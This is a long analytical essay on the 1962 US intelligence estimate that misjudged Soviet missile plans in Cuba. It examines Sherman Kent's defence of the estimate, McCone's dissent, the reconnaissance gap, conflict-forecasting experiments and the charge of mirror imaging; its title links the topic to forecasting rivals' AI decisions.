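# The 1962 Cuba missile estimate (SNIE 85-3-62), mirror imaging, and predicting rivals' AI decisions

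## What did the September 1962 estimate say, and what was known at the time?

In Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, *The Military Buildup in Cuba*, issued on 19 September 1962, US intelligence agencies assessed why the Soviet Union was shipping arms to Cuba and what might follow. Fidel Castro had taken power there in 1959 and had since allied himself with the Soviet Union. In the summer of 1962, Soviet ships began to bring in weapons on an unprecedented scale. The agencies concluded that the arms were meant to protect Castro, and that a base for strategic missiles (the medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles able to reach the United States from Cuba) would not fit Soviet policy. The first of those missiles had probably landed by then. An American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft photographed one of their sites on 14 October, and the discovery set off the Cuban missile crisis.

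Teachers of intelligence analysis now use the estimate as their standard example of mirror imaging, which means assuming that another actor sees the situation, weighs risks or makes choices as the forecaster would. People who try to predict what rival governments or companies will do with AI face a similar problem, because they too must guess at decisions that a few people make in private.

### How the agencies drafted an estimate

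A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the agreed written judgement of all the US intelligence agencies on a question, and a Special NIE (SNIE) answers an urgent one. The CIA's Board of National Estimates, which the former Yale historian Sherman Kent chaired from 1952 to 1967, oversaw the drafting. Kent's *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) describes a procedure with "eight or more stations". Research offices in the State Department and the armed services wrote contributions, which a specialist staff turned into a draft. The agencies argued over the draft in a series of meetings, and the United States Intelligence Board, a committee of the agencies' chiefs, gave final approval. An agency that disagreed could put its dissent on record. A scan of the August estimate on Cuba, released by the CIA, lists the intelligence chiefs of the State Department and the armed services as concurring and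 the Atomic Energy Commission's representative as abstaining.

The September estimate went through every stage of preparation and review. Richard Lehman, a CIA officer, traced its history in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (1962), an internal review he wrote that November for the agency's director. According to Lehman, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence asked the Board of National Estimates on 24 August to study Soviet deliveries and the dangers of missile installations in Cuba. Five days later Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, asked for a special estimate on the build-up, and the CIA combined the two requests. New aerial photographs kept making the drafts out of date, so on 7 September the Intelligence Board postponed the paper until analysts had studied the photographs. It approved the final text on 19 September. No agency dissented,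 and Lehman found no major disagreement in the paper's preparation.

### Three earlier estimates

By then the agencies had considered the Soviet military role in Cuba three times in nine months. In January, in an estimate of threats in the Caribbean over the next twenty years, they recognised that the Soviet Union could use Cuba for missile, submarine or air bases, but thought such bases "unlikely for some time to come". The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the document records their reason, which was that the bases' value to the Soviets "would probably not be great enough to override the risks involved". The September estimate used the same basic reasoning, in which Americans weighed the gains and risks for Moscow.

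*National Intelligence Estimate Number 85-62* (1962), of 21 March, looked only a year ahead and used firmer language. The political scientist Amy Zegart, in a Hoover Institution essay (2012), quotes its judgement that the Soviet Union "would almost certainly not intervene directly with its own forces" if someone overthrew Castro. She writes that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, decided about ten weeks later, between May and June, to send nuclear missiles to Cuba. The timing affects how to score the estimates, because in January and March the agencies were forecasting a choice Khrushchev had not yet made, while from August they were misreading a plan already under way.

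The estimate of 1 August, *The Situation and Prospects in Cuba*, which the State Department has since published, came out days after the first ships of the build-up docked. It predicted that Soviet aid would remain defensive, though it allowed for anti-aircraft missiles and even "a token number" of Il-28 light bombers. It put the number of Soviet-bloc military advisers at up to 350. The summary calls it "unlikely" that the bloc would station combat units in Cuba, a weaker claim than the "highly unlikely" in paragraph 29.

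### The conclusions and the reasons behind them

The CIA (1992) released the September conclusions in a volume of documents on the crisis. In conclusion A, the agencies held that the Soviet Union valued Cuba mainly for political advantage and was arming Castro against what he and the Soviets saw as a danger that the United States would overthrow him. They added that an offensive base might provoke the intervention Moscow wanted to deter, and that the Soviets "evidently recognize" this. In conclusion B, they judged that the deliveries substantially improved Cuba's air and coastal defences. They saw the resulting threat as political, because a Castro who felt safe at home would do more to stir up revolution in Latin America.

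In Conclusion C, the agencies thought the Soviets "may be tempted" to add weapons that they could still present as defensive, such as light bombers, submarines and additional short-range missiles. They thought the decision would depend largely on whether Moscow expected a US military reaction. In Conclusion D, they wrote that the Soviet Union could gain "considerable military advantage" from putting strategic missiles in Cuba or from a submarine base there, and that the base was more likely. Either would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and with Soviet policy as the agencies understood it, and would show a far greater willingness to run risks than Moscow had yet shown.

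Conclusion D contains no probability. "Incompatible" describes a clash with a pattern, and a reader could take it to mean one chance in five or one in a hundred. CIA headquarters used its own word, "unlikely", when it summarised the draft's judgment on the missiles in *Telegram 77871* on 18 September. Kent later remembered the phrase as "highly unlikely", which does not appear in the conclusions. The passages that Lehman copied from the body of the estimate also give no odds on the missiles. Their strongest expression, "almost certainly", refers to what the Soviets would expect the United States to do.

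The body of SNIE 85-3-62 gave four reasons for doubting that the Soviets would base missiles in Cuba. The most important was that they would "almost certainly" foresee "a dangerous US reaction". President Kennedy had by then publicly warned against offensive weapons in Cuba twice, on 4 and 13 September, but both warnings came months after Khrushchev's decision. The estimate also argued that Moscow had never stationed such missiles outside Soviet territory, even in its satellites, though it had secretly deployed some to East Germany in 1959. The other two reasons were that a base in Cuba would pose serious problems of command and control, and that it would need "a conspicuously larger number of Soviet personnel" than US intelligence could see on the island.

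Putting missiles in Cuba did create a command problem, and Moscow accepted it. A joint evaluation of 19 October, published by the State Department, describes Soviets as manning and controlling all the offensive missile systems, although the analysts had not yet found the communications link.

SNIE 85-3-62 recognised that missiles in Cuba would supplement a small Soviet force of intercontinental missiles, and that defying the United States in this way "would be worth a good deal if they could get away with it". Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, estimated in a letter of 28 November 1962 that the missiles, added to the Soviet intercontinental force, might have cut the weapons the US could deliver against the Soviet Union by 40%. Yet when a colleague asked him in mid-September whether the Soviets might be putting missiles into Cuba, he had answered that they would "be crazy to do it", so the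 agencies were not alone in their doubts. They misjudged how much risk Moscow would tolerate, and Lehman called their judgement on that point "gravely in error".

### The evidence in hand

The most visible evidence was shipping. According to the estimate, about 70 ships delivered weapons and construction equipment between mid-July and early September. Zegart puts this at three to four times the Soviet shipments in the whole first half of the year. As late as 29 August, however, the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the traffic probably reflected a planned increase in trade.

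Photographs taken by a U-2 that same day ended the dispute by showing at least seven sites for the SA-2, an anti-aircraft missile, in the western half of Cuba. A flight on 5 September found similar defences in the centre. Another site, at Banes in the north-east, puzzled analysts for more than a week, until a CIA study of 14 September identified it as a short-range coastal defence position, which meant that all the identified installations were defensive.

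Analysts had learned, with good reason, to distrust reports of missiles from people on the ground. The CIA's files held 211 pre-1962 reports of missile activity in Cuba, and Lehman found that every one was false or a misreading of something else. Between May and early October, photo-interpreters examined 138 newer reports. Only three described missile activity not directly linked to the anti-aircraft and coastal missiles, and the photographs contradicted all three.

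The agencies estimated that Soviet military personnel in Cuba had risen from 350 to 4,000 during 1962. Zegart, drawing on Soviet archives, puts the number at 41,900. Passenger ships were still crossing in mid-September, so fewer were presumably ashore on the day of the estimate, but the error remains very large. It bears directly on the argument from "conspicuous" numbers, because the large Soviet presence the drafters were watching for was probably already there, undetected. A February 1963 report prepared for the Executive Committee, Kennedy's crisis group, still implied a peak of only 22,000 to 23,000, with 17,000 remaining and 5,000 to 6,000 gone home with the missiles.

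Lehman thought the agencies could have drawn more from the evidence they had. They were still thinking of the slow arms programmes for Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia, in which local crews trained before the weapons arrived. The Cuban programme moved much faster, and Soviet crews were very probably manning the new sites. The Indonesian programme had also changed in August, when six submarines with Soviet crews went on war patrol under nominal Indonesian command during a dispute with the Netherlands, an American ally. This evidence did not point to nuclear missiles, but it weakened the claim that Moscow always moved cautiously far from home.

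### McCone's dissent

John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with his analysts. On 10 August he told a meeting on Cuba that the United States must face the possibility of Soviet medium-range missiles there, which Moscow could justify by pointing to American missiles in Italy and Turkey. He raised it again with the secretaries of state and defence on 21 August, and briefed Kennedy the next day. He then went on leave and argued by cable from the French Riviera. On 10 September he wrote that he found it hard to "rationalize extensive costly defenses" in Cuba unless they were meant to hide something, perhaps medium-range missiles to come later, and he suggested that the Board study Soviet motives. On 16 September, in *Telegram 23209* (1962), he warned of "danger of a surprise" and doubted that anyone could clearly distinguish defensive from offensive preparations.

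Headquarters cabled him the approved conclusions in *Telegram 78480*. In his reply of 20 September, *Telegram 25591*, he challenged the final sentence of conclusion D. He suggested that a Cuban base would give the Soviets a "most important and effective trading position" in every other critical area, "and hence they might take an unexpected risk" to get one. The agencies had counted this risk as a reason against the missiles, but on his view Moscow might accept it to gain a bargaining asset.

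McCone had a different explanation of the same anti-aircraft sites, but no secret evidence for it. The sites could not show which explanation was right, because the Soviets were already supplying such missiles to Indonesia, Egypt and Iraq without sending strategic missiles as well. McCone was wrong about timing. He expected the strategic missiles to arrive only once the air defences were complete, and Lehman found the same assumption in all the high-level discussion. That assumption made photographing western Cuba seem less urgent than it was.

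### The gap in the photographs

On 10 September, at a White House meeting, Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected to the CIA's plan for two long U-2 flights over the parts of Cuba not yet covered. A U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory on 30 August, another had been lost over China on 8 September, and officials feared a third incident. They settled on four shorter flights that kept away from known SA-2 sites, and so from the areas where the missiles were going. Lehman reconstructed the dates:

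| 1962 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August | U-2 photographs western Cuba |
| 5 September | U-2 photographs central Cuba |
| 7–8 September | First large missile equipment probably lands at Mariel |
| About 17 September | First convoys probably reach San Cristobal, in the west |
| 19 September | Intelligence Board approves SNIE 85-3-62 |
| 26 September – 7 October | The four flights cover the east, the Isle of Pines and the coasts |
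| 14 October | U-2 photographs San Cristobal |

No U-2 photographed western Cuba for 46 days, but this gap explains very little of the error in the estimate. A camera could have caught the missile equipment at San Cristobal on 17 September at the earliest, which would have left two days to process the film, interpret it and rewrite the estimate. A U-2 did fly towards eastern Cuba that day, but cloud covered its targets. At most, a flight in mid-September might have photographed early building work at Guanajay, a site for the longer-range missiles, though Lehman could not tell when that work would have become recognisable.

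The gap helps to explain why the estimate then stood for almost four weeks. The weather also contributed, with cloud on 20 of the 26 days it took to complete the four flights. The CIA analysts working on Cuba were waiting for pictures of western Cuba that nobody had ordered, because few if any of them had clearance to know the flight plans.

Reports from two refugees led to the discovery of the missiles. One had seen a convoy carrying long, canvas-covered objects through Havana on 12 September, and the other had seen a convoy heading for San Cristobal on the 17th. The CIA circulated the first report on 21 September and received the second on the 27th, both too late for the estimate. Analysts matched the two and, by 3 October, had marked the San Cristobal area as a suspected missile site. On 9 October officials recommended a flight over it, and Kennedy approved. Cloud delayed the flight until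 14 October. The pilot strayed from the planned track, but his actual path happened to cross it over San Cristobal. Interpreters identified a probable medium-range missile site the following evening, and Kennedy learned of it on the 16th.

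## How did Sherman Kent defend the estimate, and does the defence hold?

Kent answered his critics in the spring of 1964, in the CIA's classified journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He admitted that the estimators "came down on the wrong side", but argued that their method was sound, that they had read thin evidence honestly, and that Khrushchev had made the larger mistake.

### Three kinds of statement

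Kent began by dividing the statements in an estimate into three kinds. Some are plain facts, such as that the Soviet Union has a long-range jet bomber called the Bison. Others concern facts that analysts cannot observe. Some Soviet official knows exactly how many Bisons there are, but the CIA and the US Air Force can only calculate the number, and they disagree with each other. The third kind concerns things that nobody knows, often because the people in charge have not yet decided. Kent's examples included what the Soviet stance in Cuba would be a year later. He wrote that anyone who goes beyond established fact will sometimes be wrong.

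This scheme helps Kent less than he thought. Khrushchev had made his choice long before 19 September, so the drafters were dealing with a hidden fact. Kent's best-known excuse, that no estimating process can "divine exactly when the enemy is about to make a dramatically wrong decision", applies only to a decision not yet made. A hidden fact leaves traces, and an analyst can ask what they would look like and whether anyone is looking in the right place. No U-2 had photographed western Cuba since 29 August, so the lack of pictures was weak evidence that no missiles were there.

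### Did the analysts weigh the evidence fairly?

Kent saw two classic ways for an estimator to go wrong. The first is to neglect or misread evidence that contradicts a favoured theory, and he denied that this had happened with the Cuba estimate. Human observers had sent in more than a thousand items in the six months before 14 October, and the CIA's Inspector General later picked out eight that could relate to the strategic missiles. Kent thought that "no more than two or possibly three should have stopped the clock", and that none of the eight was available before the estimate went out.

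Others counted the valid reports differently. Zegart's Hoover Institution essay gives McCone's total of 3,500 reports from agents and refugees who claimed to have seen missiles. McCone accepted eight as reasonably valid, while the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviewed the agencies' performance for Kennedy, put the number at 35. Valid reports made up 1% of the total on the board's count, about 0.2% on McCone's and less than 0.1% on Kent's. The counts probably differ because a report can be consistent with missiles without being strong enough to change anyone's mind.

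Zegart thinks these were fairly good odds. She found only 23 signals of a major al-Qaeda attack in the two years before 11 September 2001, when the National Security Agency was intercepting about 200 million messages and calls a day. But Kent's stronger point was about dates, and he is mostly right about them. One possible exception is a report from Castro's personal pilot about "many mobile ramps for intermediate range rockets", which the board's chronology dates to 9 September. Reviewers later thought it significant. The CIA analyst who handled it was looking for targets to photograph, found the report too general and gave it routine priority.

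A more serious gap concerns Soviet precedent. According to a January 1961 memorandum to the secretary of state, a special intelligence working group had concluded that as many as 200 medium-range missiles might have moved into East Germany between 1958 and the autumn of 1960. Zegart notes that this finding does not appear in the September estimate, whose drafters stated that Moscow had not put such missiles even in its satellite states. Kent did not mention the finding in his defence. It was uncertain, but it bore directly on one of the estimate's main arguments and had been in government files for twenty months before the estimate was issued.

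### The argument from Soviet caution

Kent explained that the analysts, lacking direct evidence, turned to indirect signs. They looked first at the weapons arriving in Cuba, which seemed designed to let Castro hold out against anything short of a major attack. They reasoned that Moscow would expect the political consequences of such an attack to deter Washington. They then considered that Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises and must have known how furious Americans were about a communist Cuba. Kent wrote that the overall pattern of Soviet foreign policy "shouted out its negative".

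Kent conceded that the analysts "did not go on to argue" that Moscow might try to strengthen the deterrent further by sending long-range missiles and calling those defensive too. This concession matters because a cautious, defensive motive could also have led to the missiles. Michael Douglas Smith gives a similar account of Khrushchev's reasoning in *The Perils of Analysis* (2007), in the same CIA journal. In Smith's account, Khrushchev worried about an American invasion and calculated that Washington would not dare to act if it learned of the missiles after they were operational. The drafters had treated the American reaction as a reason for Moscow to hold back, and apparently did not consider that Moscow might plan to avoid it.

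Smith's main criticism is that Kent's essay shows no sign of anyone challenging the premise that the Soviets understood how angry Americans were about Castro. He argues that an explicit check would have raised the question of how well Moscow read American opinion, and might have led Washington to spell out its feelings to the Soviets. He grants that this might not have changed the forecast, but thinks the drafters could at least have stated the assumption so that readers could judge it. Smith relies on what Kent wrote two years later, which is an imperfect guide to what the drafters discussed in 1962.

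Still, the last pages of Kent's essay support him. Kent wondered whether Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, had reported the American mood, and whether the Kremlin had ignored him because it trusted stolen documents more than an embassy's reading of the newspapers. He knew from defectors that Soviet intelligence prized such documents and passed raw reports to leaders with little evaluation. These were good questions, and most did not depend on hindsight.

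Kent also guessed that Moscow had seen American setbacks at the Bay of Pigs, in Berlin and in Laos as a sign of weakening resolve. Smith, citing the historian John Lewis Gaddis, says Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive. If so, Kent was still misreading him in 1964.

### Worst cases and revisions

Kent considered two ways the estimators could have protected themselves. They could have listed what the Soviets might do without choosing among the possibilities, which would have been useless to anyone who had to plan. Or they could have written a "worst case" estimate, which assumes that an adversary may do every harmful thing in his power, whatever the consequences for himself. Kent thought readers of such estimates either stop listening or get scared and choose a bad policy.

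Kent had a harder time explaining why the estimate stood unchanged until 14 October. By early October the CIA had a photograph of a Soviet ship carrying crated Il-28 bombers and the first ground reports that fitted strategic missiles. The Board reopened an estimate only if the subject was still important and firm new evidence pointed to a significantly different judgement. Kent argued that the new reports could not have justified a reversal and at most would have led the Board to soften "highly unlikely" and add a sentence or two about a possible "dangerous threat". That would have made "a better record on paper", but he doubted it would have moved the government to "crash action".

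The situation required only one flight over western Cuba, however, not crash action. A softer estimate that included a warning might have helped someone argue for that flight, though cloud cover in those weeks could still have delayed it.

Kent also said that policymakers were getting the new information anyway through the CIA's current intelligence reports, which ran to about ten thousand items a year, compared with 50 to 80 estimates. The advisory board's findings, as Zegart relates them, damage this argument. Before 14 October, CIA analysts put nothing about a possible offensive build-up into the president's daily intelligence checklist, because they wrongly believed that a rule forbade such reports without photographic proof. The checklist therefore did not give the president, the most important reader, the information that Kent said policymakers were getting.

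### Four conditions and one mistake

Kent thought that predicting a foreign government was usually not very hard. A leader will act as expected, he wrote, on four conditions:

1. He is in his right mind, or at least "not demonstrably unhinged".
2. He cannot decide on a whim by himself, and must at a minimum talk to advisers.
3. He knows his country's traditional forces, its accepted interests and the broad policies that serve them.
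4. He is well informed, because his diplomats and spies have told him what he needs to know.

These conditions narrow a leader's choices enough for a careful analyst to work out the likely one. When they fail and the leader "zigs violently out of the track of 'normal' behavior", an analyst without hard evidence will probably misjudge him every time. Kent believed this had happened in 1962. "We missed the Soviet decision", he wrote, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He blamed an "aberrant faction" in the Soviet leadership whose view had won for a time.

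The conditions are a sensible checklist if the forecaster uses them before making the forecast. Kent applied them afterwards, when they can excuse any failure, because a wrong prediction can be taken as proof that the leader was not behaving normally. His own questions about Dobrynin suggest that the fourth condition was the doubtful one. He offered no evidence for the aberrant faction.

Zegart calls it odd to blame an adversary for being unpredictable. By the same logic, she writes, American agencies could blame China for entering the Korean War, or India and Pakistan for their nuclear tests in 1998. Analysts whose job is to warn should look hardest at whatever breaks the pattern, and by September 1962 the shipments to Cuba had plainly broken it. Smith makes the related criticism that the drafters modelled a Soviet leader as "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood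 American public opinion, and do not seem to have examined that model. In his view, Kent blamed Moscow's decision-making for a problem that arose partly because experts find it hard to recognise a radical change in their own field.

Kent had also been far more confident about prediction earlier in his career. He wrote in his 1949 book on strategic intelligence that, with enough information, analysts ought to make shrewd guesses about what a country would do "in any circumstance whatsoever". J. Peter Scoblic, who quotes the passage in *Beacon and Warning* (2018), a study of Kent's career, calls this hubris and traces it to the postwar belief that social science would soon predict human behaviour much as physics predicts the behaviour of matter. Kent's office foresaw the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, but missed the building of the Berlin Wall and Khrushchev's fall. In 1964 Kent still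 claimed that estimates had called events correctly in "hundreds of cases". Nobody can verify that figure, and Abbott Smith, who succeeded him, concluded that a complete statistical audit of the estimates was impossible.

Kent argued that events had partly vindicated the estimators. They had believed that the United States would react strongly to missiles in Cuba, and it did. When Khrushchev backed down on 28 October, they saw that he too had realised his error. So the misjudgement of Soviet intentions, Kent wrote, "got an ex post facto validation". But the crisis validated only the premise about Washington. The forecast also needed Khrushchev to share that premise in the spring of 1962, and he either did not share it or thought he could get round it. An estimator who assumes that his opponent understands the estimator's country as well as he does makes the error Smith describes.

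### Was "unlikely" reasonable, and was it enough?

Some people who know the case well still side with Kent. Russell Jack Smith, who later headed the CIA's analytic directorate, agreed in a 1989 memoir that the crisis was not a failure of analysis. The scholars James Blight and David Welch, whom Michael Douglas Smith quotes, thought McCone's correct hunch "holds no interesting general lesson for intelligence assessment". Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote the classic study of surprise at Pearl Harbor, pointed out that Soviet experts inside and outside the government shared the estimators' view.

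They have a fairly strong case that missiles looked unlikely on 19 September. One wrong forecast does not show that the odds behind it were bad, since things with a one-in-ten chance happen one time in ten. In *The Limits of Prediction*, Bobby W. (2019), a serving CIA analyst, says that analysts do well when they extend a trend, but that even the most seasoned are "throwing darts" when they forecast a break from it. The East German report and the untested premise about Moscow should have lowered the drafters' confidence, but probably not enough to make missiles seem the likelier outcome.

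The defence is weak on the separate question of whether the estimate should have warned readers about the unlikely outcome. According to Zegart, none of the four estimates of 1962 told policymakers to watch for an offensive base, or named any sign other than large troop numbers that might change the judgement. Kent's objection to worst-case estimates does not answer this criticism, because he was objecting to the habit of predicting every possible disaster, while the drafters needed to single out one danger, say roughly how likely it was and list what would reveal it. He accepted this when he described the sentences that an October revision might have added.

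Kent had even campaigned for part of the remedy, numerical odds, though Conclusion D of the Cuba estimate gave none. Scoblic recounts that Kent once asked colleagues what odds they attached to the phrase "serious possibility" and got answers ranging from 20% to 80%. He then urged estimators to state odds as numbers. When someone complained that this would make the CIA sound like a bookmaker's, he replied, "I'd rather be a bookie than a goddamn poet."

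In fairness to Kent, Smith thinks that most policymakers of the time wanted a single definite answer, and that demand for alternative scenarios began to grow in the mid-1990s. Forecasting a single outcome remained a problem after Kent's time. Bobby W. cites a 1983 CIA panel that reviewed the judgements made before major surprises. It traced the worst errors to such forecasts and to a "prejudice toward continuity". The agencies later began to publish unlikely scenarios as separate "alternative analysis", which Bobby W. thinks implied that readers could ignore them. He wants disruptive possibilities in the main text, with signs to watch for.

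### Seeing through the other side's eyes

Critics also told Kent that he should have looked at the world as the Soviets did. This infuriated Kent, who called taking the other side's view the "first rule" of estimating. He compared such critics to people who tell pastry cooks about "wheat flour". Intelligence services hired country experts to understand how other governments saw the world, and his own had tried to reason like the Soviet leadership.

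Kent dismissed red teams, groups told to think and act as the opponent. He described an intelligence service that staffed a mock Kremlin with its own officers and former communists. They soon produced "impeccable Marxist solutions" that Stalin or Khrushchev would have ignored. He argued that people who understand communists in general may still know little about the few who run Soviet policy.

Two forecasting researchers, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, have tested both approaches on real conflicts. In *Role Thinking* (2011), they studied the advice to stand in the other person's shoes. They gave naval postgraduates and university students descriptions of conflicts and of everyone's role in them. Participants considered what each party would want and how likely it was to get it, and chose from three to six possible decisions.

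The alternative is simulated interaction, in which each player reads only their own role, stays in character and negotiates with people playing the other parties. Their decision is the forecast. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) compared this method with the predictions of game theorists and of students using unaided judgement. It used eight disguised conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a corporate takeover and the 1975 confrontation between Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates. In an earlier paper, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked specialists to predict the same eight conflicts, with industrial relations experts, for example, predicting the labour disputes.

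| Method | Forecasters | Forecasts | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | – | – | 28% | all three |
| Unaided judgement | students | 354 | 31% | Green |
| Unaided judgement | experts | 106 | 32% | Green and Armstrong |
| Knowledge of game theory | game theorists | 101 | 31% | Green |
| Role thinking | naval postgraduates | 101 | 31% | *Role Thinking* |
| Role thinking | students | 107 | 33% | *Role Thinking* |
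| Simulated interaction | students | 105 | 62% | Green |

Green found that the most common answer from the simulations was right for seven of the eight conflicts, while the most common answer from the game theorists was right for three.

These results count against Kent's first rule. People who thought hard about the other side's view beat guessing by three to five percentage points. Expertise did not help much either, and specialists with less than five years' experience did slightly better (36%) than those with more (29%). But the researchers had disguised the conflicts, so experts could not use what they knew about the people involved, which was the knowledge Kent valued in his Soviet specialists. The results also suggest that he drew too broad a lesson from the mock Kremlin. Its failure is unsurprising because, as he describes it, the team had no American team to play against, which made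 the exercise closer to role thinking than to simulated interaction.

This evidence is too weak to conclude that a simulation would have predicted the missile deployment. The three papers come from the same small group of researchers and reuse many of the same conflicts, so they don't independently confirm one another. Green compiled most of his lists of possible decisions after the outcomes were known. Only one of his eight conflicts was between states, and in that one the students' unaided judgement was already right 51% of the time, compared with 90% in ten simulations. A 2014 blog review of *Role Thinking* adds that the experiment compared individuals who thought about roles with groups who acted them out, so some of the gap could come from working in a group.

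The reviewer also asks how to write the roles for a crisis still in progress, when information is missing or deliberately false. For one employment dispute, Green interviewed the three main participants and let them comment on his drafts. In 1962 the same analysts who thought Khrushchev cautious would have written his role, and the players might well have repeated the analysts' mistake.

Smith recommends structured techniques such as analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts set out rival explanations and test the evidence against each. He cites no trial of whether this improves forecasts. In 2004, Green and Armstrong tested a much simpler structured method. They randomly divided 52 students into two groups and gave each student four conflicts, with about half an hour for each. One group picked the most likely decision. The other imagined 100 similar situations and estimated how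 many would end in each way, a method meant to make people consider more possibilities. Both groups were right 33% of the time. An analyst with a file of real precedents might do better than students who had to imagine similar situations.

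## Was the error mirror imaging, a wrong prior, or something else?

Estimators are usually accused of mirror imaging, but the term covers several mistakes. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of essays first written for CIA analysts, describes it as a way of filling gaps in what analysts know about the other side. In 1977, for example, American agencies had evidence of what looked like a South African nuclear test site. Many analysts, especially those who knew little about South Africa, dismissed the evidence because Pretoria had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful. Heuer concedes that analysts with no insight into the other side may have no better method, but he thinks the result deserves little confidence.

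In the Cuban case, the charge of mirror imaging could mean that the estimators assumed Soviet leaders had American values, knowledge or sense of risk. Deciding which requires knowing what Khrushchev wanted and expected.

### Khrushchev's decision

Raymond Garthoff's *Cuban Missile Crisis* (1988) reconstructs the decision to put missiles in Cuba from Soviet sources. Garthoff advised the State Department on the Soviet bloc during the crisis. One of his main informants was Sergo Mikoyan, who drew on the unpublished memoirs of his father Anastas, the first deputy prime minister in 1962. In late April or early May of that year, Khrushchev raised the idea with Anastas Mikoyan alone. He then widened the discussion to include the senior party official Frol Kozlov, the foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, the defence minister Rodion Malinovsky and the missile commander Sergei Biryuzov. The full Presidium,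 the party's ruling committee, learned of the decision only afterwards.

Khrushchev planned to install the missiles secretly and present them to Kennedy as an accomplished fact after the congressional elections in November. At the end of May, Biryuzov travelled to Cuba with a delegation of agricultural experts to find out whether Castro would accept the missiles and whether the Soviets could hide them. Castro agreed, and Biryuzov reported that the Soviets could hide the missiles. Couriers carried every message about the plan. The group did not seriously consider an open agreement with Cuba, like the one the United States had made with Turkey, although two of Kennedy's senior advisers later agreed that Washington would have found an open agreement much harder to oppose.

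Soviet sources disagree about the main motive. Sergo Mikoyan stressed the defence of Cuba, which had been the official explanation since 28 October 1962, when Khrushchev had to justify withdrawing the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade. Many Soviet officials told Garthoff privately that the principal aim was to offset the American lead in intercontinental missiles. Smith, following Gaddis, puts the defence of Cuba first. The Soviets planned 40 launchers and 80 missiles, which seems a lot just to deter an invasion, though a larger force would also have been a better deterrent. The same missiles served both purposes, so Khrushchev did not need to choose between them.

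### Values, knowledge or risk?

The estimators judged Soviet goals fairly well. The September estimate described a Soviet Union that wanted to save Cuba's communist government from an American attack it thought possible, and that would gain militarily from missiles there, which roughly matches what Khrushchev wanted. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) accuses American analysts of the early Cold War of projecting "their own proclivities" onto Soviet leaders, but that criticism doesn't fit this part of the estimate well.

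An analyst who had asked what the United States would do in the Soviet Union's place might even have made a better forecast. The United States had placed medium-range missiles in Turkey, across the Black Sea from the Soviet Union, and McCone had drawn that parallel in August. One of Khrushchev's aides said that Khrushchev got the idea of putting missiles in Cuba after Malinovsky pointed across the sea and mentioned the missiles in Turkey.

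The evidence for the charge about knowledge is stronger. The estimate said that the Soviets "evidently recognize" how Washington might react to an offensive base, and Smith criticised the drafters for not testing this. Soviet officials did sometimes misread Washington. In October, after the Americans had found the missiles, Gromyko reported home that a military adventure against Cuba was "almost inconceivable", according to a bulletin of the Cold War International History Project, which publishes documents from communist archives. Kennedy, too, assumed that the Soviets understood American intentions. He told Anastas Mikoyan after the crisis that it was "well known" that the United States had not threatened to invade Cuba that spring or summer, according to a record released by the National Security Archive. He may have been arguing for effect, but Soviet leaders who remembered the Bay of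 Pigs had little reason to agree.

Still, Khrushchev's secrecy suggests he knew the deployment was dangerous, as the estimate said he would. If he had expected Americans to tolerate the missiles, he would have had much less reason to hide them until after an election. He apparently underestimated how firmly Kennedy would respond once the secret was out, since Garthoff thinks he hoped until at least 25 October to keep the missiles that had already arrived.

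The estimate's clearest error was about risk. Its drafters expected the danger of an American reaction to deter Khrushchev, but he thought that secrecy would reduce the danger and that the gains justified the remaining risk. Jonathan Renshon titled his 2009 study of the case *Mirroring Risk*, which describes the error more exactly than "mirror imaging" does. In a 1998 article, Garthoff blamed a lack of "estimative empathy", meaning that the agencies did not appreciate how strong the defensive and deterrent purposes of the deployment were. This criticism is fair if it is about the strength of those purposes, since the drafters had identified the defensive motive themselves.

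### Doubters in Moscow

The Soviet official Anastas Mikoyan also doubted the plan. According to his son, he told Khrushchev that Castro would refuse the risk and that the Americans would detect the missiles early. His objections suggest that thinking like Americans was not the only reason the estimators doubted the plan.

Mikoyan was wrong about Castro. A Cuban leader quoted in another bulletin of the Cold War International History Project did dislike the proposal, but for political reasons and "not because of the military risk". So Mikoyan misjudged an ally's attitude to risk, much as the Americans misjudged an opponent's. He was right that the missiles would be detected, and later complained in a speech published by the National Security Archive that they had been "sticking up just like they were at a military parade".

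Gromyko's view is harder to establish. Garthoff found that Gromyko took part from the start, though not as a decision-maker. In 1989 Gromyko claimed that he warned Khrushchev of a "political explosion" in the United States. The Soviet Foreign Ministry papers released later cannot confirm this because, as the Wilson Center notes, they include no internal evaluations or records of debate between ministries. The evidence for both men's doubts also comes from memoirs and recollections, and people tend to remember having doubted a plan that failed.

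Even with that discount, Mikoyan's objections weaken the simple charge of mirror imaging. The estimators reasoned much as at least one senior Soviet leader did, but they failed to allow for Khrushchev hearing such objections and going ahead anyway. The plan came from the head of the government, not from the "aberrant faction" Kent had blamed. Khrushchev's son wrote in American Heritage that a leader will "trust his own intuition more than all the intelligence agencies". Dobrynin, whose reports from Washington Kent had wondered about, told Garthoff that Khrushchev often made foreign policy without asking his diplomats. Dobrynin learned of the missiles from Kennedy's broadcast on 22 October.

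### The missing precedent

The drafters also judged the risk by what the Soviet Union had done before, and an analyst can misuse such a record without projecting their own thinking onto a rival. Forecasters use a record like this to set a prior, the probability they give a claim before counting the new evidence. The reference class is the set of past cases they take the prior from.

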